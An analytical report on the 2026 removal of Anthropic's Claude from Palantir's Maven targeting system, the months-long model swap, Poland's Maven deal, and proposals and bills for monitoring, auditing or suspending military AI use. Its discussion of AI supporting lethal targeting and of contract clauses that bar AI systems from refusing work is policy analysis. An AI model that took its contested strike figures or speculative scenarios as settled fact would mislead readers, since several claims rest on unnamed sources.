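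CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Software can't account for all of that, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Montgomery's estimate to CBS News, in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, implies more than 500 strikes a day. The White House total averages about 340 a day, so he was probably describing the busiest days.

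Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Unless Sankar left out the time that other people spend checking the targets, people spend little time checking them. He also said that AI does not pick the targets.

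### Claude's share of the work

Accounts of Claude's part in this are hard to combine because reporters often describe Maven and Claude as one system. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post wrote that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that it recommended weapons, taking stocks into account, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Vision models and ranking software could do most of this without Claude. The legal assessment is the most likely task for a language model, but neither newspaper assigns it to Claude in The Decoder's summary.

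A source with direct knowledge told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting intelligence reports by summarising them and finding patterns and relevant passages. The BBC's sources said that analysts organised satellite and drone imagery in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

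Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an optional add-on to Maven. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. Citing the journalist Shashank Joshi, it says Claude gave no targeting recommendations directly but helped coordinate Maven's other parts. Joshi describes targeting as a chain of staff work. A commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises. Planners then turn the result into a plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Each step involves a lot of reading and writing, so a model that shortens this work affects the outcome even if it never names a target.

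The strike on a primary school in Minab, on the first day of the war, shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the intelligence records did not show that the two had been separated some time between 2013 and 2016. Klare notes that officials told the New York Times the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Defense One accepts that the records were wrong but blames the pace of targeting, which left too little time to check them. A language model given only those records would have repeated the mistake, but one also given a recent report that mentioned the school might have caught the contradiction. No one has said publicly whether anyone asked a model to check.

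According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a senior defence official declined in May to discuss whether AI had played any part in the strike, and the full extent of Claude's use in targeting was still not public. The best-supported description is that Claude handled text and answered questions. The claim that it also proposed targets rests on unnamed sources, who may not have distinguished Claude from the software around it.

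### Why a simple swap took months

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". This is probably true of Palantir's software, since AIP can change the model in many workflows at once.

But somebody must first install the new model on the classified network and connect it to Palantir's software, and officials must approve it for each network where Maven runs. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that such software changes can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

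Some of this work was already complete. Microsoft had been authorised for about a year to run OpenAI's models on secret and top-secret data. In March OpenAI also started offering its models to US agencies through Amazon's cloud, including for classified work, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Even so, Stanley expected the change to take more than a month. He told Bloomberg that engineering work had begun on several models for government-owned environments, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*.

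The replacement also has to do the jobs that people had set up for Claude. Two people told Reuters for *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with "Claude code", and one of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The phrase may refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which case the programs it had written would keep working without it. Prompts written for Claude itself are harder to transfer, because the people who wrote them will have adjusted the wording to suit Claude.

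Suppose an officer writes a prompt telling Claude to list every vehicle in a patrol report with its map coordinates, which the next step in the workflow plots on a map. Claude keeps including vehicles that the patrol only heard, so the officer adds a line telling it to leave them out. A different model might apply that line too strictly and drop trucks that the patrol saw from a distance. It might also write the coordinates in another format, leaving the map empty. The formatting error is less harmful because somebody will notice an empty map.

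The Pentagon found similar differences in its own trials. From early March, 25 heavy AI users in five regional commands tried OpenAI and Google models on a platform separate from Maven. The models answered the same prompts differently, and testers got better results when they varied their prompts by model, the official told Bloomberg in the report that The Star carried. The official gave no scores or rankings.

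Retesting takes staff time too. If a command tried ten known cases on each of 300 workflows, someone would have to read 3,000 answers. At two minutes an answer, that is 100 hours for one model, and the Pentagon wanted several. Users who have learned where Claude goes wrong will also keep checking those places while the new model makes mistakes elsewhere. Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, worried that this bias would be slightly worse in the early stages of the change.

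### From the March order to the October statement

The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News.

The Marine Corps was the first to act. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs its Project Dynamis, said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*). Stanley's engineers were still preparing the alternatives, so the Marines apparently expected to use Maven without a language model for a while. That supports Defense One's view that Maven could work without Claude, at least for people who had not yet built much on it. On 25 May, The Star carried a Bloomberg report that other parts of the military still relied heavily on Claude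 in Maven for operations against Iran.

On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that everything in Maven, or otherwise run by Palantir, had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he and Bloomberg are both right, Maven switched models around June or early July, about four months after Trump's order.

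On 5 October, ten days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply chain designation, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement. But the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Kahn attributed the delay to how deeply Claude was integrated into Maven, and said such models are "not just plug and play".

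This doesn't necessarily contradict Michael, since the last tenth of the work may have been outside Maven. But if Claude was still running inside Maven in late September, his account was wrong by months. He had a reason to make the change look easy, because he had led the talks that made it necessary. The BBC's sources, who include former officials and contractors, may have known about only one office. Still, it seems clear that some military staff used Claude for about seven months after Trump's order, and that the Pentagon missed its own deadline by about five weeks.

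### The models that took over

Sankar said on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that application developers choose among them. He was describing the department as a whole, so his list doesn't prove that all of these are available in Maven. Michael gave better evidence for two of them, saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

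Neither man published measurements. Michael's comparison may also have been uneven, because the Pentagon had little reason to install a new version of Claude in Maven after February, so users would have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been "concern" about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other suppliers, but the official who described the trials to Bloomberg said that heavy users had resisted less than the Pentagon expected.

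Nobody has said whose servers run the new models in Maven. Amazon hosted Claude and now offers OpenAI's models, so it may still be the host even though the model developer changed.

### Maven becomes a permanent programme

On 9 March, five days after Reuters reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, an approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. This status gives a supplier steadier funding than a prototype contract does. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September, moved oversight to the Pentagon's AI office and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. According to CSIS, budget documents show that the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion in the 2027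 fiscal year for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system, but do not show Maven's share.

James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, and he linked the rise to the Iran war. Palantir had claimed that the number doubled every six months. By Mazol's figures, doubling took up to eight months, so it isn't clear that the war sped up growth or that losing Claude stopped it. These totals probably include people who rarely log in.

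In September 2025 the Marine Corps announced a Maven licence covering all Marines, but until a new agreement in October 2026 only selected units could use the system, and only on the secret network. The new agreement opens Maven to every command, including the reserve, on any network where Marines have access. About 5,500 Marines had used the system by the summer of 2026, according to UA.News. The Corps has already replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application, so units that do no targeting will also need the software.

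### Poland and the promise of control

NATO allies also use Maven, and some share intelligence with Washington through it, according to CSIS. Poland has made the largest European purchase with a published price, agreeing to pay about $300 million over five years, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. TechRadar reports that the system will be codenamed Saturn and run on both classified and unclassified systems. Every command and branch of the Polish armed forces will get access. Officials spent three years on tests, talks and exercises before signing.

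Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, the defence minister, promised that the keys, servers and information would be in the "exclusive possession" of the Polish military. If Poland holds the only encryption keys and runs the servers itself, Palantir can't read Polish data from outside, and no American company can switch off the storage as Microsoft did to Israel's Unit 8200 on Azure.

The promise does not mention language models. Palantir could install a model on Polish servers, which is easy with an open-weight model such as Nemotron but requires the developer's consent for a closed one. Otherwise Saturn would have to send its prompts to a model hosted in the cloud, and Polish information would then leave Polish servers, at least briefly, which would be hard to reconcile with the minister's words. In TechRadar's account, neither he nor Palantir said which models Saturn will use, who will choose them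 or whose usage policy will apply.

Control of the servers would not protect Poland from a dispute in Washington either. Suppose Saturn used a model whose developer the Pentagon then banned. The American ban covers contractors' work for the Pentagon, so Palantir could probably still supply the model to Poland. But it would have to maintain a separate Polish version with its own prompts and tests, and it might prefer to move everyone to the replacement model. Polish staff could keep the old copy running on their own servers, but they would get no new versions and might lose Palantir's support.

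Poland is continuing two AI projects of its own, Airon and Nefryt, and European companies are offering alternatives to Palantir. The German company Helsing sells an intelligence platform called Clarity and says its technology remains under European authority. Thales of France is discussing its HexaForce command software with several NATO members, and in June Saab of Sweden agreed to buy a tenth of Comand AI, a French company that makes planning software. Using a European integrator would remove the dependence on Palantir, but if its software ran on American language models, it would still depend on the companies that develop them.

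### Replacing a developer and replacing an integrator

Palantir's engineers had to rebuild parts of Maven during a war. The main Maven contract is fixed-price, so the company may have absorbed the cost unless the Army paid separately. Neither has published a figure. Palantir also lost a model that some people in the Pentagon liked. The episode was awkward because Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, and its commercial customers could choose among many models, but Maven's classified version depended on one. On 12 March Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that its products "will probably be integrated" with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

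Anthropic lost its military business in Maven within months, while Palantir kept its place and gained a permanent programme and tens of thousands of users. Claude's popularity delayed its removal, but the delay gave Anthropic no bargaining power because the company could not withdraw the copies already in use.

Removing Palantir would mean replacing the data connections, access rules and workflows as well as the model they call. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, and a military that has retired those can't easily go back to them. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed the lack of links to email and other software in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work.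 This is one person's estimate, but it suggests how much the connections matter, because GenAI.mil already offered frontier models at the time.

Michael's solution to depending on one model was to buy several, but Feinberg's memo committed every service to one integrator's product. The Pentagon still has some protection, because it owns its data, Congress can cut the budget, and Anduril's Lattice does part of the same job for the Army. Mazol also wants government-owned data centres because the department is short of secure computing power. These would reduce its dependence on cloud hosts, though probably not on Palantir.

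Palantir has never had a dispute with the Pentagon like Anthropic's because it does not try to control how the government uses its software. If it refused a use, the Pentagon would have the same legal powers against it as against Anthropic, but would probably need more than 180 days to remove it.

Sankar now promotes the ability to switch models and says it drives Palantir's commercial growth. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument makes sense for a customer who has just watched the Pentagon lose a supplier. Building on Palantir's platform makes it easier for such a customer to replace a model developer, though each workflow it builds there makes it harder to leave Palantir.

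## Proposals to let developers see and limit military uses through intermediaries

Anthropic never saw what military analysts asked Claude in Maven, and it had no part in deciding when the model was removed from the system. In 2025 and 2026, lawyers, researchers and US senators published many proposals for overseeing military AI, but most would inform Congress or Pentagon officials rather than the developer.

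Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the United States now governs military AI through individual deals, which bind only the companies that sign them. She wrote that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a supplier keeps after delivery.

### Seven mechanisms

The entries below assume a model that runs on an air-gapped network inside an integrator's software.

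| Mechanism | What the developer would learn | What would change on the network | Contract that would carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flow-down of the developer's limits | That every company accepted them, but nothing about use | Nothing | Every contract in the chain, including the military's |
| Notice of a new class of use | The type of use and its starting date | Units keep a register of workflows, and an officer releases a short notice | The military's contract with the integrator, and the integrator's with the developer |
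| Usage summaries without classified details | Rough totals for each type of task | A program sorts and counts requests, and an officer releases the totals | The same two contracts |
| Cleared developer staff on site | Details that they could not share with uncleared colleagues | Staff get accounts that can read the logs | The developer's direct agreement, with the integrator's consent |
| Logs held by an inspector general or auditor | Possibly only whether the auditor found a breach | A copy goes to storage that neither the unit nor the integrator can alter | The military's contract with the integrator, plus a law giving the auditor access |
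| Joint approval of changes to prompts and filters | The wording of each change | The software holds a change until a cleared reviewer signs it | The same contracts as for notice |
| Suspension with a transition period | Nothing, since it must already know of a breach | Someone inside removes the model or blocks a workflow | The developer's direct agreement, or both contracts in the chain |

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the broadest bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 2 June. It defines a "covered contract" to include hosting, integration and fine-tuning as well as development, so a flow-down rule that used this definition would reach Amazon and Palantir as well as Anthropic. However, the bill's oversight rules for high-risk uses place duties on the Pentagon and do not require anyone to pass on a developer's usage policy.

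The same bill contains the clearest notice rule. The Defense Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees of Congress 15 days before first deploying a category of "high-consequence" AI, which includes AI that supports lethal targeting. The notice would describe the mission, the tests, the safeguards and the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment. A developer would need a contract term to get similar notice, and even then might receive only a line such as "target recommendation, from 1 July".

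None of the main bills proposes usage summaries for developers, joint approval of prompts or a developer's right to suspend, and no named author seems to have worked these ideas out in detail. But the Pentagon has published something close to a usage summary when it suited the department. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief swore in a June 2026 lawsuit against xAI that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the Iran war. That claim is hard to reconcile with reports that Claude was then Maven's only language model. The statement gave the task, scale and period without identifying any targets.

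Regular summaries of military use would be riskier. If targeting questions rose from 50 a day to 5,000 in the week before an attack, anyone who read a weekly report would have warning of the attack. Quarterly totals released after a delay would hide the date but still show that targeting questions had increased.

OpenAI says its agreement already provides for cleared staff, but an integrator would also have to give them access to its logs. Several bills would require the military to keep such logs. One, before the U.S. Congress, would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" for review after a strike. None of the provisions Just Security describes would give the records to an inspector general, the official who investigates a government department from within, or to an outside auditor. A custodian of the records would also need Palantir's full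 archive, because the customer's export can omit what automations did.

If a command ran 300 workflows and changed each one twice a month, joint approval would take reviewers 150 hours a month at 15 minutes per change. Delay would matter more, since an officer who has to fix a prompt during an attack cannot wait for a signature. Reviewers could check only changes that give the model a new tool or remove a filter.

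A right to suspend is the hardest right to enforce on a closed network. The developer could supply a licence key that expires unless someone renews it, but that would be the kill switch the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could restrict a model to approved devices. More speculatively, the chips could verify the limits on a military system such as a drone. The proposal is about guarantees between states. Adapting it to a usage policy would require the Pentagon to buy chips that could block its own orders, which seems unlikely.

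The type of contract also matters, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains. An other transaction agreement can include any of the seven mechanisms, but Tillipman notes that a developer must negotiate for a dispute process or a right to terminate. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends using these agreements to add terms on a model's reliability and governability until officials write new guidance. It notes that models built for classified work will probably never get the outside scrutiny that comes with a public release. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues more broadly for using contracts this way, because a buyer can influence a system's design before deployment. Both proposals would strengthen the government's position, but developers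 would have to negotiate their own terms.

### A planning assistant that turns to targeting

Suppose an Army division uses a planning assistant on an air-gapped network. The developer licenses the model to an integrator, and the developer's policy allows planning but bans choosing targets. In January, staff use the assistant to summarise reports and compare supply routes. In March, an officer builds a workflow that lists enemy positions near each route. In May, another officer has the model rank those positions by threat. In July, an administrator lets the model add the highest-ranked positions to the division's target list, where an officer confirms or rejects each entry. By September, the model proposes 200 targets a day, and the officer spends 20 minutes reviewing them, or six seconds each.

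The model's version never changes, and each step looks like a small improvement. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a new review when AI capabilities are significantly modified, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, but a new prompt probably would not count as significant. Just Security also found that the bills focus on the final decision to use force and barely address developing and nominating targets, which this assistant does.

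A notice rule works only if someone recognises that a new class of use has begun. The March workflow might count, because Gillibrand's bill lists "intelligence fusion" for lethal operations among its high-risk uses, but staff would more likely report the change in July or not at all. The bill also appears to require notice only when the Pentagon first deploys a category. If another command had already used AI to recommend targets, the division's change would not require notice. The developer's contract would have to require notice from each command, or for each workflow that changes a target list, to be of help to the developer.

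An auditor with the logs could detect the change without waiting for a report. Counting the entries would show that the model added none to the target list in June and about 6,000 in September. If the software recorded times, the auditor would also see the six-second reviews. The auditor could send that finding to Congress and tell the developer, in one unclassified sentence, that a customer was using the model to recommend targets.

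If the developer then used a suspension right with a 90-day transition, the assistant could propose another 18,000 targets before the period ended, and the division would then lose its planning tool. The integrator could instead remove the model's permission to write to the target list. That might take minutes and would leave the summaries and route comparisons working, though officers could still copy the May ranking into the list by hand. Removing the permission is probably better than suspending the model, but the Army would have to agree to it in advance. If its contract allowed any lawful use, the Army could argue that choosing enemy positions as targets is lawful.

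### The General Services Administration's clause

In early 2026, GSA drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have moved control away from developers. It would have covered AI bought through GSA, including some military purchases, and overridden any conflicting terms from the contractor or the developer. The government would have received a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required anyone to retrain the model. A separate filter that blocked target selection would therefore probably have broken the clause, while a refusal trained into the model's weights might have been allowed.

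The draft's strong flow-down rule favoured the government by making the company that signed with GSA answer for the developer's compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have to vouch for an AI provider whose click-through terms it cannot negotiate.

Under the draft, developers would have learned almost nothing about how agencies used their models. "Eyes off" rules limited human access to government data to what was strictly necessary for running the service or responding to incidents, which would not have included reading prompts to check for policy breaches. The government could see a log of each access. The draft also required a trail of the steps between question and answer, and 30 days' notice before a new company joined the chain, but only the government would have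 received these. It let the government suspend use over poor performance but gave developers no right to suspend use. An agency and its contractor could agree different terms for a particular order, including the licence, so a willing agency could have accepted a developer's limit.

GSA released the draft clause on 6 March and planned to add it to its standing contracts that spring, but postponed this after industry asked for more time, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. On 17 June it proposed a revised version about safeguarding data in language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision moves away from the any-lawful-purpose licence and gives contractors written notice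 and a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause. These changes would help developers mainly with civilian agencies, because Hegseth's order still puts "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's own contracts.

### The objections and the replies

Military officers object that they cannot fight if they need a supplier's consent. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the danger "supplier boundary control", meaning that a company's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what a country's armed forces can do. It argues for models that the military can replace. A suspension that begins in a quiet period could take effect in the middle of a campaign. Even an unused right to suspend a model could do harm, because a careful commander would avoid relying on that model for anything important. Sam Altman accepted much of this when he told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get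 to make operational decisions."

This argument is strong against joint approval and suspension but much weaker against notice, summaries and audits, which inform someone without giving them a say. Making models replaceable doesn't remove the dependence, as the months spent replacing Claude showed. A suspension clause could let the Defense Secretary extend the transition during hostilities if he told Congress, although a secretary who disliked the developer's limits might extend it for as long as he could.

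Another objection is that companies have no democratic authority over war. In ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro argues that Congress should set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to pressure from the executive branch or private contract terms. OpenAI's July principles, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, similarly give companies a role in helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", and the company backs legislation on the highest-risk uses. If every developer set its own rules, the same army might face different limits depending on which model an officer used, and those limits could change when a company replaced its chief executive.

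Until Congress acts, the government interprets its own lawful-use contracts, and Tillipman writes that a contractor's remedies usually come too late. Developers also know where their models fail, which legislators mostly do not. That knowledge justifies a right to be told about military uses and to give warnings, but hardly a veto over a lawful operation.

Private limits are also weak in practice because the Pentagon could switch to a less restrictive supplier. Altman predicted that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." According to a separate Lawfare article, only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president.

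Pressing for rights to monitor or limit military use could also give the Pentagon legal grounds to exclude a developer. The D.C. Circuit's ruling treats openly training limits into a model as a form of manipulation, so the Pentagon could easily describe a right to approve prompts or suspend service as a supply risk. It might even object to usage summaries, since the same law covers extracting data. Congress could change the law so that controls the Pentagon has accepted in writing do not count against a supplier. Giving oversight to someone who sells nothing to the military would avoid the problem.

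Auditors have other advantages, since they can hold clearances, have no model to promote, and can compare several developers' models in the same command. Their findings could matter even when AI did not cause a mistake. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, and a log outside the chain of command would preserve such evidence.

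But the government has been cutting the staff who would do the work. The Senate's defence bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that the Pentagon's AI strategy gives officials more power to waive rules while the purchasing workforce shrinks. The Pentagon's process for buying software also has gaps. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting AI through that process and found plenty of general guidance on human oversight, but no mandatory planning document or review stage that put it into effect.

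Congressional committees can receive secret notices, but a notice sent 15 days before a deployment leaves little time to object, and members cannot read thousands of prompts. The developer would also miss faults that only it can fix, such as a tendency to misread coordinates. Auditors could report such faults to the developer without revealing where they occurred. Schiff's bill would add confidential and anonymous channels for personnel to report misuse, which would cost little and would not depend on anyone reading logs.

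### The 2026 defence bill

Congress's main opportunity to legislate in 2026 was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. It largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's version would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and targeting AI, and to intervene or stop them. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The systems would have to keep records of target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined, and also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

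The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Its safeguards are less detailed than the Senate's, but one of them fits the invented division better. That safeguard would require Pentagon policy to cover AI that supports decisions about force, including "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The assistant would probably fall under that policy from the start, months before anyone connected it to a target list.

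According to published descriptions, neither version gives developers a right to see or stop a use. Both would also make "government purpose rights" the default in Pentagon contracts. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) noted that the Senate text does not address how these rights would pass to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. Congress had thus not settled how terms pass along the chain, even for rights the government itself wanted.

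A vote to begin debating the Senate's bill on the floor failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, after Democrats objected to the war in Iran and the level of spending. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked Congress to put robust safeguards in the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that negotiators expected to release the final package within days. The article described the package's limits on chip sales to China but not its rules on military AI, so it was unclear which of those rules had survived.

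Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), which would give him a leading part in writing the next defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance. Committees can demand documents and testimony without a new law, so they could ask Palantir and the Pentagon for records that no developer has been able to get.
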